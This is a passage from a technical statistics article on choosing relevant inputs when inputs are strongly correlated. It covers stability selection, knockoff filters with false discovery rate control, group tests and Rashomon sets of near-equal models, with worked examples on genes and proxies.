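where β is slightly above 1 and nobody measures z. The analyst has x₃ and two proxies for z, x₁ and x₂, each equal to z plus a small independent error. As the penalty falls from a very high value, inputs enter the lasso one at a time. In large samples, one of the proxies almost always enters first and x₃ enters second, because once one proxy is in, the other has little left to explain. Each proxy is equally likely to be the one that enters.

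Suppose stability selection keeps the first two inputs the lasso selects in each half-sample. The share of half-samples that include x₃ then tends to 100%, while x₁ and x₂ each appear in about half. A threshold of 0.6 would keep x₃ and drop both proxies for z, although z has a stronger effect on the outcome than x₃. The lasso alone, stopped after two inputs, would keep x₃ and one proxy and predict better.

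The proof covers only the case where β is just above 1 and the proxies' errors shrink at a certain rate as the sample grows. If β were much larger, both proxies could enter before x₃.

Faletto and Bien also ran a simulation under less special conditions. Each of 1,000 datasets had 200 observations of 100 inputs. Ten inputs were proxies for an unmeasured variable z, which had a coefficient of 1.5, and each proxy had a correlation of 0.9 with z. Ten more inputs affected the outcome directly, with coefficients falling from 1 to 0.32, and the other 80 were noise. Leaving out every proxy adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the squared error. Including one proxy cuts this to 0.43, a reduction of 1.82, while including the strongest direct input reduces the error by only 1.00, so a proxy is the best input to select first.

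Stability selection tended to rank the direct inputs above all ten proxies. But for most model sizes, its top-ranked inputs predicted worse than the same number of inputs chosen by a single lasso run.

### Counting votes by group

As a remedy, Faletto and Bien propose cluster stability selection, which counts votes for groups of correlated inputs. A group gets one vote for each half-sample in which the method selects at least one input from that group. The analyst has to supply the groups, using prior knowledge or a clustering algorithm. Shah and Samworth's limit still applies, with groups in place of inputs.

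The analyst can then represent a selected group by its most frequently selected member, a simple average, or an average weighted by how often each member was selected. If the members are all proxies for one unmeasured quantity, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each proxy's error. In the simulation with ten proxies, using the most frequently selected member gave better predictions than both the lasso and ordinary stability selection. Averages predicted better still, but Faletto and Bien note that the comparison is a little unfair, because an average of ten proxies counts as one term in the model even though it requires ten measurements.

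They also tried the method on 1,058 plants of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a species common in genetics research, using 1,000 genetic variants to predict flowering time. Over 100 random splits of the data, the vote-weighted version gave the most accurate model of any method tested. The versions that average were also the most stable at 20 to 35 terms, the model sizes with the best predictions.

The results depend on how inputs are grouped, and real correlations often don't form clear groups. Zhang and colleagues avoid groups with feature subspace stability selection (FSSS). Instead of counting votes, FSSS gives each input partial credit from each half-sample, equal to the share of the input's variance explained by the inputs selected from that half-sample. This share is the single-input case of the subspace similarity used earlier to score selections.

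Suppose the breast cancer genes H3F3A and EIF5B are each selected in half of the half-samples, never together. Ordinary counting gives both a stability of 0.50. With partial credit, H3F3A gets 1 from each half-sample where it was selected and 0.95, the square of the two genes' correlation, from each of the others, for an average of 0.97. EIF5B gets the same average, so both genes pass easily. FSSS then builds models one input at a time and keeps only those that stay close to most of the half-sample selections. It does not put both genes in one model, since the second would add almost nothing, but reports several stable models, some with H3F3A and some with EIF5B.

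Zhang and colleagues compared the three ways of counting on a synthetic dataset, with a threshold of 0.8 for each:

| Method | Inputs selected | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Stability selection | 0 | 17.38 |
| Cluster stability selection | 8 | 9.20 |
| FSSS | 12 | 0.32 |

This dataset was designed to show the problem. The advantage was smaller on the real breast cancer data, where FSSS selected more genes than the other methods and predicted about as well or better.

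Partial credit has the same weakness as subspace similarity when the goal is to find which input matters. If a study of genes A and B is so large that the selection method picks gene A in every half-sample, ordinary stability selection correctly reports gene A alone. Gene B is never picked, but its partial credit is 0.98, so FSSS would present it as an equally good alternative. An analyst with that much data should also check how often each gene was picked.

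Stability measures can be adjusted in the same way. Method Q in the table alternates between two sets of near-copies and has a Φ of only 0.05, although all its selections carry almost the same information. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, treat two inputs as interchangeable if their correlation is at least 0.9 in absolute value. To compare two selections, they count the inputs in each that are missing from the other but have a near-copy there, and add the smaller count to the overlap. They then correct for chance using thousands of random selections from the same data. Method Q scores 1 on this measure, the maximum.

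They attribute instability to too few observations, near-copies among the inputs, and different sets of inputs that carry the same information. Their measure adjusts only for near-copies. If one selection contains an input and another instead contains several weaker inputs that together determine it, the method still scores as unstable.

### A selection can be stable and wrong

A method can have a stability of 1 and still be useless, for example if it always selects the first three inputs in the spreadsheet regardless of the data. Some serious methods are also stable partly because some of their choices don't depend on the data.

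Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, remove the correlations between inputs before running the lasso. They take the inputs in order and subtract from each one the part that earlier inputs can explain, so whatever an input shares with later ones is attributed to the earlier input. In their example, which has 100 observations of five inputs, x₂ is exactly 0.8 times x₁ and only x₁ affects the outcome. The lasso selects whichever of the two comes first in the order, even if that is x₂.

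Nouraie and colleagues prove that removing the correlations makes the lasso more stable in Faletto and Bien's setting, for any order of the inputs. However, their guarantee of selection consistency requires each relevant input to come before the irrelevant inputs correlated with it, so they first sort the inputs by predictive power on the full dataset. In the one study in six where gene B happens to fit the 200 patients better than gene A does, a ranking by fit would put gene B first in every half-sample. The votes would no longer split between the two genes, but would go mostly to gene B.

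A proxy can also be selected in every run without any sorting. In a simulation by Meinshausen and Bühlmann with 200 observations of 200 inputs, only x₁ and x₂ are relevant, and x₃ has a correlation above 0.5 with each of them. As in Zhao and Yu's three-input example, the lasso always adds x₃, so repeating it on half-samples doesn't help. Their randomised lasso instead gives each input a randomly chosen penalty in every run. When x₃ gets a heavy penalty and the other two get light ones, adding x₃ no longer makes the total penalty smaller, so the lasso leaves it out. Over many runs, x₁ and x₂ are still selected nearly every time, and x₃ far less often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso can be selection-consistent where the lasso isn't, as long as the relevant coefficients are large enough and no small group of inputs is too close to being redundant.

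Faletto and Bien's simulation with ten proxies is the clearest evidence against choosing a method by stability alone. They scored stability there too, with the measure of Nogueira and colleagues. Stability selection was the most stable method at most model sizes because it ignored the proxies, and so it missed the strongest signal in the data. It selected the same direct inputs every time, because those have no near-copies. The other methods were right to select a proxy early, but they selected a different one in each dataset, which lowered their stability scores.

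Checking whether a selection repeats on new samples filters out chance associations better than it filters out proxies. An irrelevant input that looks useful only because of noise in one sample is unlikely to look useful in the next. A proxy's correlation with the outcome is real, so it recurs in every sample from the same population.

### Tuning for stability and accuracy together

Combining stability with accuracy makes more sense than maximizing stability alone, because a method can raise stability by leaving out relevant inputs. When tuned for the lowest error, the lasso admits irrelevant inputs, many of which change from sample to sample and so lower stability. Among settings that predict about equally well, the most stable one should therefore select fewer irrelevant inputs.

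For the lasso, Nouraie and colleagues choose the smallest penalty whose stability Φ is above 0.75. If there is none, they choose the smallest penalty whose stability is within one standard deviation of the highest.

Bommert, Rahnenführer and Lang (2021), in *Employing an Adjusted Stability Measure for Multi-Criteria Model Fitting on Data Sets*, tested the idea on a logistic regression that limits the number of inputs without shrinking their coefficients. For each possible limit, they ran tenfold cross-validation and recorded both the accuracy and the stability of the ten selections. They discarded every setting more than 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best. Among the rest, they discarded those with a stability more than 0.1 below the highest, and then took the most accurate setting left. (Any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their observations, so these stabilities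 are higher than new samples would give.)

Bommert and colleagues simulated datasets with 100 observations and 200, 2,000 or 10,000 inputs, five of them relevant. The inputs were either all distinct or came in blocks of 5, 15 or 25, with correlations of 0.95 within each block. They gave credit by group when scoring the selections.

When some inputs were near-copies of others, tuning for both accuracy and the adjusted measure selected far fewer irrelevant or redundant inputs than tuning for accuracy alone. It missed slightly more relevant inputs, and its accuracy on new data was about the same. The improvement appeared at every block size with 200 inputs, but only at larger block sizes with thousands of inputs. The unadjusted measure gave little or no improvement in most settings, presumably because it penalised harmless swaps between near-copies.

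Stability selection did worse in the same test. It selected almost no irrelevant inputs but also few relevant ones, and its predictions were less accurate. With 200 inputs, it missed more of the relevant ones as the blocks grew, as expected from vote splitting. When there were no near-copies, it predicted as well as the other methods and selected the fewest irrelevant inputs.

Joint tuning matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary tuning with fewer inputs on eight of 12 real datasets. Five of those eight contained many near-copies and needed the adjusted measure. Joint tuning neither helped nor hurt on the other four datasets. Stability selection was less accurate than the other approaches on seven of the 12.

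Accuracy can fall further when a method keeps only one input from each correlated group. In *TangledFeatures*, Sunny (2025) predicts the shape of a small molecule from the distances between its atoms, many of which rise and fall together. The method keeps one distance from each correlated group, then drops those with low importance in a random forest. Across ten resamples, its selections were much more repeatable than those of two standard methods. For one of the two angles that describe the molecule's shape, a linear model explained 87% of the variance with the selected distances and 93% with all of them. A random forest explained 98% with the selected distances and 83% with all of them. This is a single small test case, so the results are weak evidence about other data.

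## Testing inputs with a controlled rate of false selections

Repeating a selection on new samples does little to exclude proxies. Only gene A still adds information about the marker once the other gene is known. An analyst can use prediction error to measure this difference by comparing two models that differ by a single input.

### Leaving out one input at a time

The method, called leave-one-covariate-out, starts from a model that uses all the inputs. The analyst removes input j, refits the model so that the other inputs can compensate as far as possible, and compares the two models' errors on new data. In a linear model, the true increase in error is βⱼ²(1 − Rⱼ²), as derived earlier, where Rⱼ² is the share of the input's variance that the other inputs explain. The increase is zero for an irrelevant input, however strongly it is correlated with the outcome. It is above zero for a relevant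 input unless the others determine it exactly. When the model includes both genes, dropping gene A raises the error from 1.00 to 1.02, and dropping gene B leaves it at 1.00.

This is the best defence of prediction error as a guide to relevance, but it does not justify the usual practice of ranking whole models by accuracy. Some model always ranks first, and it can contain many irrelevant inputs, like the tuned lasso that selected 42 of them. The increase in error from dropping one input has a natural reference value of zero, so the analyst can test whether it is larger and state how often such a test goes wrong.

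The refit is essential. Shuffling gene B's values between patients in Lab B's model without refitting raises the error from 1.02 to 2.98. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains that shuffling raises the error according to the size of the input's coefficient, even if other inputs carry the same information. Shuffling therefore measures how much a model depends on an input rather than whether the input is relevant.

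*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) turned the idea into a test that works with any kind of model. The analyst fits both models on one part of the sample. For each case in the other part, the analyst calculates how much larger the error is without input j, then tests whether these differences tend to be above zero. If the method selects inputs, the analyst also has to repeat the selection without input j. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) notes that the new selection may have little in common with the old one.

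*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that, for the best possible models under squared error, an input is relevant if dropping it increases the error. But some relevant inputs can be dropped without increasing the error, such as one that makes the marker more variable without changing its average. The result may also not hold for real models, which can fall short of the best possible ones. If the marker depended on the square of gene A's activity and the model were linear, an irrelevant input that tracked the square would reduce the error and look relevant.

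### How correlation weakens the test

As the correlation between the genes approaches 1, the increase from dropping gene A approaches zero. The earlier sample-size formula still applies, so detecting gene A takes about 812 test patients. A t-test of gene A's coefficient would need only about 200 patients for a signal of the same strength, but it relies on the linear model being correct.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, also point out that when the true increase is zero, the spread of its estimate is proportional to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, and that close to zero the spread is somewhere in between. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable near zero, where the increases for strongly correlated inputs lie. Verdinelli and Wasserman knew of no interval that is both valid everywhere and as short as possible, so they widen theirs.

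They also propose measuring the increase in error that would result if input j were independent of the others. In a linear model with rescaled inputs this is βⱼ², so it is 1 for gene A and 0 for gene B at any correlation. But estimating it requires data on patients with high gene A and low gene B, and there are hardly any. The confidence interval widens as the correlation rises, and *Feature Importance* (2023) notes that it becomes infinitely wide when the correlation is perfect.

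### From single tests to a list

Someone who tests 1,000 inputs at the 5% level should expect up to 50 false positives. The standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, selects inputs from their p-values while limiting the false discovery rate. It needs valid p-values, and its guarantee doesn't cover every pattern of dependence between them.

Candès and colleagues tested the usual p-values for logistic regression on 500 observations of 200 inputs, 20 of them relevant. An irrelevant input had a p-value below 5% in 19% of runs. It had one below 0.1% in 2.3% of runs, more than 20 times as often as it should. In another test, with no relevant inputs, the p-values were about as inaccurate with 5,000 observations of 2,000 inputs as with 500 observations of 200. With more inputs than observations, the usual p-values do not exist.

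Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, add fake inputs to the data and use them, instead of p-values, to estimate how many irrelevant inputs a method selects. The method must be as likely to select a fake as a real input that is irrelevant but correlated with a relevant one. Shuffling the rows of the real data doesn't produce such fakes, because it keeps the correlations among the fakes but removes those between fake and real inputs. In a simulation with 100 inputs, all correlated at 0.3, and a target false discovery rate of 20%, shuffled fakes led to an actual rate of 46%. Barber and Candès's own fakes, called knockoffs, gave 12%.

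### Knockoffs step by step

The later version by Candès and colleagues has three steps.

1. For each input xⱼ, build a fake x̃ⱼ without looking at the outcome. The fakes must meet the swap condition: exchanging any set of inputs with their fakes leaves the joint distribution of all the real and fake inputs unchanged.
2. Fit one model to the real and fake inputs together. With the lasso, record for each pair Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|, the size of the real input's coefficient minus the size of its fake's.
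3. Choose a threshold τ and select every input with Wⱼ ≥ τ.

For normally distributed inputs with variance 1, the swap condition fixes nearly all the correlations. The fakes of two inputs must have the same correlation as the inputs themselves, and so must one input and the fake of the other. Only the correlation between an input and its own fake can be chosen, within limits. It equals 1 − sⱼ, where sⱼ measures how much the fake differs from its input.

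Gene B shows why this works. Its fake has a correlation of 0.99 with gene A, just as gene B does, so the fake predicts the marker as well as gene B. Gene B's W is equally likely to be positive or negative. Candès and colleagues prove that the signs of W for irrelevant inputs behave like independent fair coin flips. About as many irrelevant inputs therefore have W ≥ t as have W ≤ −t, and the total number with W ≤ −t serves as a slightly pessimistic estimate of the false selections. For a target rate q, the threshold is

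τ = the smallest t > 0 with (1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose twelve inputs have W values of 3.1, 2.7, 2.4, 2.0, 1.6, 1.3, −0.9, 0.8, 0.6, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and the target rate of false selections is 20%.

| t | Inputs with W ≥ t | Inputs with W ≤ −t | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 1 | 0.25 |
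| 0.8 | 7 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.3 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1.6 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |

The smallest t that meets the target is 1.3, so the method selects the first six inputs. Without the added 1 in the formula, it would select eight, but the guarantee would then cover only a modified false discovery rate, which can be noticeably lower than the actual rate when few inputs are selected.

Because of the added 1, the numerator is never below 1, so a nonempty selection must contain at least 1/q inputs. With a 10% target, the method selects either nothing or at least ten inputs. If only three genes are relevant, at least 70% of the genes in any such selection are irrelevant, and the method can keep the average at 10% only by selecting nothing in at least six out of seven studies.

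Tuning the lasso for the lowest cross-validation error does no harm in step 2, because it treats real and fake inputs alike. The tuned lasso still gives nonzero coefficients to irrelevant inputs, but it does so equally often for fakes, and the threshold accounts for this. Candès and colleagues advise against the one-standard-error rule here because the rule found fewer relevant inputs when the signal was weak.

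Barber and Candès compared methods on 3,000 observations of 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, 30 of them relevant, with a target false discovery rate of 20%. Knockoffs with the added 1 found 61% of the relevant inputs, with an actual false discovery rate of 15%. Benjamini–Hochberg found 49%, with an actual rate of 19%. With the correction that makes it valid under any dependence, Benjamini–Hochberg found only 19% of the relevant inputs.

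They also looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to each of 16 drugs, and checked the results against lists, from a different kind of study, of mutations that are more common in treated patients. Most of the positions on the viral proteins that knockoffs selected were on the lists. The match was slightly better overall than for Benjamini–Hochberg, though results varied between drugs.

### Why strong correlation makes fakes too good

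A relevant input can only score higher than its fake if the two differ. The simplest construction gives every pair the same gap, defined as one minus the correlation between the original and its fake. The swap condition limits this gap to 2λ or 1, whichever is smaller, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.95, λ is 0.05, so the largest gap is 0.10 and each fake has a correlation of 0.90 with its original. Choosing the gaps to minimize the average correlation between originals and fakes often helps, but it gives the same result here.

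The table shows roughly how often a relevant input x₁ scores higher than its fake with 100 observations and noise variance 1. The score is the input's covariance with the outcome, one of the simpler options Barber and Candès list. An irrelevant input scores higher than its fake half the time.

| Correlation of x₁ with its proxy | Correlation of x₁ with its fake | x₁ scores higher, β = 1 | x₁ scores higher, β = 0.2 |
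|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | almost always | 85% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 94% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 76% | 57% |

The method performs worse than these figures suggest, because a relevant input also has to beat its fake by more than the threshold. As the correlation rises, the false discovery rate stays under control, but the method finds fewer and fewer relevant inputs. When Barber and Candès raised the correlation between neighbouring inputs to 0.9, knockoffs typically selected fewer than five inputs.

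In the equal-gap construction, one pair of highly correlated inputs can make the gap small for every input, because all the gaps depend on the smallest eigenvalue. In the superconductor data of Sharma and colleagues, that eigenvalue is about 0.00005, so all 81 fakes would have a correlation of 0.9999 with their originals. Constructions that allow a different gap for each input avoid this, but they still can't give near-copies large gaps.

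### What must be known about the inputs

The original method of Barber and Candès assumes a linear model with normal noise and at least as many observations as inputs, but it assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed. The version by Candès and colleagues allows the outcome to depend on the inputs in any way and allows more inputs than observations. However, the analyst must know the joint distribution of the inputs, and the observations must be independent draws from the same population.

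Researchers seldom know the distribution of the inputs exactly. They come closest when they set the inputs themselves, as in some gene experiments, or when they have many extra measurements of the inputs without outcomes. Otherwise they estimate it, often by matching only the averages and covariances. Candès and colleagues tested the effect of estimation errors in a simulation with 800 observations of 1,500 inputs and a 10% target for the false discovery rate. A covariance estimate that was off by nearly 50% gave almost the same results as the true covariances. With worse estimates, the fake inputs became closer copies of the originals and the method found fewer relevant inputs, but the false discovery rate stayed below the target. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations with normally distributed inputs and have no proof behind them.

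With the same knowledge of the inputs, an analyst can also test one input at a time by repeatedly redrawing its values from their distribution given the other inputs and recomputing its score. In a simulation with 600 inputs, this conditional randomization test found more relevant inputs than knockoffs did, but it took about three years of computing time, compared with six hours for knockoffs.

### Testing groups of inputs

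If the data can't separate gene A from gene B, an analyst can still test whether the pair matters by dropping both genes and refitting the model. This raises the error from 1.00 to 2.00. The expected increase reaches two standard errors with about 24 test patients, compared with 812 when only gene A is dropped. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package for such tests, calls this method leave-one-group-out.

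Dai and Barber (2016), in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*, extended knockoffs to groups of inputs in the same way. The swap condition needs to hold only for whole groups, so a fake no longer has to match its original's correlations with the other inputs in the group. For the two inputs with a correlation of 0.95, the fake pair can be uncorrelated with the real pair, whereas the single-input version needed a correlation of 0.90 between each fake and its original. The guarantee limits the expected share of selected groups that contain no relevant input.

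One simulation used 3,000 observations of 1,000 inputs in 200 groups of five, with 20 relevant groups. As the correlation within groups rose towards 0.9, ordinary knockoffs quickly lost the ability to find the relevant groups, while the group version lost little of that ability.

Testing the pair of genes together loses detail, because a significant result doesn't tell a drug company which one to block. But it resolves the objection that Candès and colleagues raised against geneticists who report regions while counting errors for single variants, because the error rate now applies to the same units as the findings.

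Candès and colleagues used a related approach to study Crohn's disease, with 377,749 genetic variants measured in 4,913 people. They clustered the variants by correlation, chose one representative per cluster using a fifth of the people, and tested the representatives. This gave twice as many discoveries as the original analysis, but each test is of the representative and only approximates a test of its cluster.

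Katsevich and Sabatti (2017), in *Multilayer Knockoff Filter*, control the false discovery rate for single inputs and for groups at once, with little loss of power compared with controlling it for single inputs only. A researcher can therefore report individual variants where the data support them and still control the false discovery rate among the reported genes. The method does not make nearly identical inputs easier to separate, and *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024) calls the sample size needed to separate them "astronomical" when the effects are weak.

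### Two uses from 2026

Nir and Keinan (2026), in *Select-then-Knock*, designed a method for researchers who can afford laboratory tests on only a few candidate genes. It splits the patients at random into two halves. It uses stability selection on one half to shortlist at least ten genes, then runs knockoffs on the shortlist alone using the other half. It repeats this for 25 random splits and keeps the genes selected in at least 13. Each knockoff run has a high target, 50%, because with the added 1 a 10% target would never allow a selection of fewer than ten genes.

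The test used the real activities of 19,201 genes in 800 cancer cell lines, with simulated outcomes. The table gives averages over ten datasets with three relevant genes each. Stabl, an earlier method, uses artificial inputs to set the threshold for stability selection.

| Method | Relevant genes found | Genes selected | Share of selected genes that are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, cross-validated | 100% | 24.7 | 86% |
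| Stabl | 97% | 8.0 | 38% |
| Select-then-Knock | 97% | 2.9 | 0% |

With ten relevant genes, Select-then-Knock found only half of them, and just under 2% of its selections were irrelevant. In 180 simulated datasets with no relevant inputs, it never selected anything, while the cross-validated lasso selected something in 113. In a simulation with 20,000 inputs, ordinary knockoffs applied to the full list selected nothing in any of ten datasets. A version of Select-then-Knock with a longer shortlist found 90% of the relevant inputs, and 6% of its selections were irrelevant.

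Nir and Keinan do not guarantee a false discovery rate for the final list. The majority rule removes occasional errors but reinforces persistent ones. If the splits are treated as independent draws, an irrelevant gene with a 30% chance of being selected in each split makes the final list about 2% of the time, and one with a 70% chance does so about 98% of the time. Nir and Keinan also construct an artificial selector whose output is half wrong in every split and whose final list is usually entirely wrong, so the error rate in each split is a poor guide to the error rate of the final list.

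Shortlisting can also change which inputs are relevant. If gene B happens to look better in the first half of the patients and gene A misses the shortlist, gene B becomes relevant among the remaining inputs, and knockoffs will correctly select it. Nir and Keinan acknowledge this problem. The method is also a poor choice when only one gene matters. In ten simulated datasets with one relevant input, it found that input in only two.

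*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a leave-one-out check as one part of a wider screen. The software fits many kinds of simple model to DNA or RNA sequences and reduces each model to its ten most important features. It then checks whether a feature recurs in random subsamples, whether it is associated with the outcome on its own, and whether the model loses accuracy without it. Gene B would easily pass the first two checks. Only the third tests relevance, and only relative to the features still in the model.

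One test case concerned Polycomb proteins, which help keep genes switched off. Saveliev and colleagues studied stretches of mouse DNA from which a drug had removed a Polycomb-related chemical mark, comparing 1,860 where the mark returns quickly with 3,929 where it returns slowly. Biologists already knew that the density of CpG, a C followed by a G in the sequence, was important, and every type of model that could represent this density selected it. Its form varied between models and included raw counts, ratios to the expected count, and the number of distinct six-letter sequences containing CpG.

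These versions are near-copies, so removing just one would barely reduce a model's accuracy. SeqMaestro merged them into a single feature, which passed all three checks. On its own, the merged feature achieved an AUROC of 0.84 on held-out sequences, compared with 0.87 for the best ten-feature model. Unlike two correlated genes, the versions all describe the same property of the sequence, so merging them lost nothing important to a biologist.

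## Reporting all the near-equal models instead of one

A group test reports gene A and gene B as a pair, so the analyst does not have to choose between them. The analyst can also avoid the choice by collecting every model that predicts about as well as the best one and checking which inputs those models share.

Breiman (2001) used the term Rashomon effect for the existence of many different models with nearly equal error, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same crime. His main example was linear regression with five inputs chosen from 30. There are about 140,000 such selections, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. He illustrated this with three possible equations, two of which had one input in common, while the other shared none with either. He saw the same effect in other models. Removing a random 2–3% of the data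 could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error, and 100 runs of a small neural network ended in 32 different solutions that predicted about equally well.

The set of near-equal models, which the literature calls the Rashomon set, contains every model of a chosen kind that satisfies

error ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest error

The analyst chooses the tolerance ε. With ε = 0.05, the set includes models whose error is up to 5% above the lowest. Some researchers instead set the cutoff a fixed amount above the lowest error. Several of the methods below measure error on the training data, with a penalty for larger models, so a model can belong to the set and still do worse on new data.

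### A small example

Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ + e, where the inputs and the noise e all have variance 1. A third input, x₃, has no effect on y but has a correlation of 0.99 with x₂. The input x₁ is unrelated to both. The table gives the error for each subset of the inputs, using the best coefficients for that subset.

| Inputs used | Mean squared error | Within 5% of the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.00 | no |
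| x₁ | 2.00 | no |
| x₂ | 2.00 | no |
| x₃ | 2.02 | no |
| x₂, x₃ | 2.00 | no |
| x₁, x₂ | 1.00 | yes |
| x₁, x₃ | 1.02 | yes |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.00 | yes |

The simplest summary is how often each input appears. All three near-equal selections contain x₁, while x₂ and x₃ each appear in two of them.

Counting ignores how much a model uses an input. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure a model's reliance on an input by how much shuffling its values raises the error. They then find the lowest and highest reliance over all the near-equal models, a range they call model class reliance. Among linear models with no negative coefficients and an error of at most 1.05, the ranges in the example are approximately:

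| Input | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.55 | 2.45 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2.45 |
| x₃ | 0 | 2.30 |

Every good model relies on x₁. A good model can omit either x₂ or x₃, but omitting both raises the error to 2.00, which the importance ranges for the individual variables don't show. A variable importance cloud keeps the full list of importances for each model, so an analyst can see that the models with little reliance on x₂ rely heavily on x₃. FSSS also returns several models and keeps the same information in the form of separate selections.

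The set barely distinguishes the relevant input x₂ from its proxy x₃, and more data would not change this, since the errors in the example are exact. Tightening the tolerance to 1% would remove the selection of x₁ and x₃, leaving only models that use x₂.

### How to find the set

An analyst with three inputs can list all eight selections by hand, and computer programs can do the equivalent for small decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents one such program, SORTD, which finds the best tree first and then lists the others in order of score. A tree's score is the share of cases it misclassifies plus a fixed penalty for each leaf, the end point where the tree makes its prediction.

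SORTD can return trees in order, starting with the lowest (best) score, because a tree consists of a first test and two smaller trees, one for each answer, and its score is the sum of theirs. In the paper's example, the best two left-hand trees score 0.10 and 0.40, and the best two right-hand trees score 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination scores 0.20. Replacing the left tree with its second-best option gives 0.50, and replacing the right tree gives 0.42, so SORTD returns 0.42 next and keeps 0.50 for later. It does this for every possible first test and always returns the tree with the lowest remaining score. An earlier program, TreeFARMS, finds every tree within the tolerance but not in order, so an analyst who stops it early may miss the best trees. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

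For linear models with a limited number of inputs, Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, use a search method called branch and bound. The program takes one input at a time and splits the search into two branches, one for models that must include the input and one for models that can't. For each branch, it calculates a lower limit on the error of any model in it. An ordinary search for the best model abandons a branch once this limit reaches the lowest error found so far. To collect the near-equal models, Liu and Lodi abandon a branch only when the limit exceeds (1 + ε) times the lowest error. The program stores each selection that meets this threshold, and if a better model lowers the threshold, it deletes the selections that no longer qualify.

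When the search finishes, the list of selections is provably complete, unless the analyst has told the program to keep only the best N. But the list contains only one fitted model per selection, so reliance ranges calculated from it can be too narrow. In the example above, all three fitted models have a coefficient of exactly 1 on x₁ and a reliance of 2, while the full range of reliance is 1.55 to 2.45.

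Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, search across several kinds of model, including linear models, single trees, boosted trees and neural networks. They drew 8,000 random settings for each kind, and each setting took 100 model fits to evaluate by cross-validation. To avoid evaluating them all, their algorithm uses the settings already tried to predict the errors of the rest, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the setting that most reduces the uncertainty about which model is best and which ones are within the tolerance. Because each setting yields only one fitted model, the algorithm finds only a sample of the near-equal models.

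### What two recent studies found

Liu and Lodi tested their method on simulated data with a yes/no outcome, 1,000 observations and 1,000 inputs. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.9, and the ten relevant inputs, each with a coefficient of 1, were spaced 100 positions apart. The models could use at most ten inputs. With a tolerance of 10%, the program saved the best 1,000 selections.

The inputs that appeared most often, and those with the highest reliance, were nearly all relevant. The main exception was input 599, which stood in for the relevant input 600 and had similar importance. Liu and Lodi conclude that the two are nearly interchangeable. An analyst with real data would learn that one of two neighbouring inputs matters, but not which one. These results come from a single simulated dataset, and because the list was limited to 1,000 selections, the frequencies may not hold for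 the whole set of near-equal models.

Ewald and colleagues compared their sets, which mix different kinds of model, with the sets of small trees that TreeFARMS finds, using a tolerance of 5%. For COMPAS, a dataset researchers use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the mixed set contained 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks, 33 ordinary decision trees and some models of every other kind. They measured importance by shuffling and rescaled it so that each model's most important input scored 1. One input based on prior offences scored close to 0 or close to 1 in most of the TreeFARMS trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the mixed set.

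The importances varied with the kind of model on every dataset, though by different amounts. On two datasets, breast cancer and car evaluation, no tree of the type TreeFARMS produces was accurate enough to enter the mixed set. A set built from one kind of model can therefore contain only models that are nearly equal in accuracy but clearly less accurate than the best available.

### Why no single ranking fits every model

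Many analysts want to rank the inputs by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when good models disagree, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance. A stable ranking is the same for every model, and a complete ranking orders every pair of inputs.

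The theorem requires only that, for some pair of inputs, the first is more important in one model and the second is more important in another. In the example, the model with x₁ and x₂ and the model with x₁ and x₃ meet this condition for x₂ and x₃.

Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must rank one of the two inputs above the other, say x₂ above x₃. Because it is stable, it ranks them that way for every model. But one of the models relies more on x₃, and a ranking faithful to that model must put x₃ above x₂, which is a contradiction.

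The argument works for any kind of model and any measure of importance, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with the proof software Lean. It concerns how important inputs are to models, so it does not rule out a correct answer about which inputs are relevant. In this case gene A is relevant and gene B is not, regardless of the fitted models.

### Reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness, the requirement that a ranking order every pair of inputs. An analyst fits many models, often 25, that differ only in their random seed, and averages each input's importance over them. If the average importances of two inputs differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, the analyst reports a tie.

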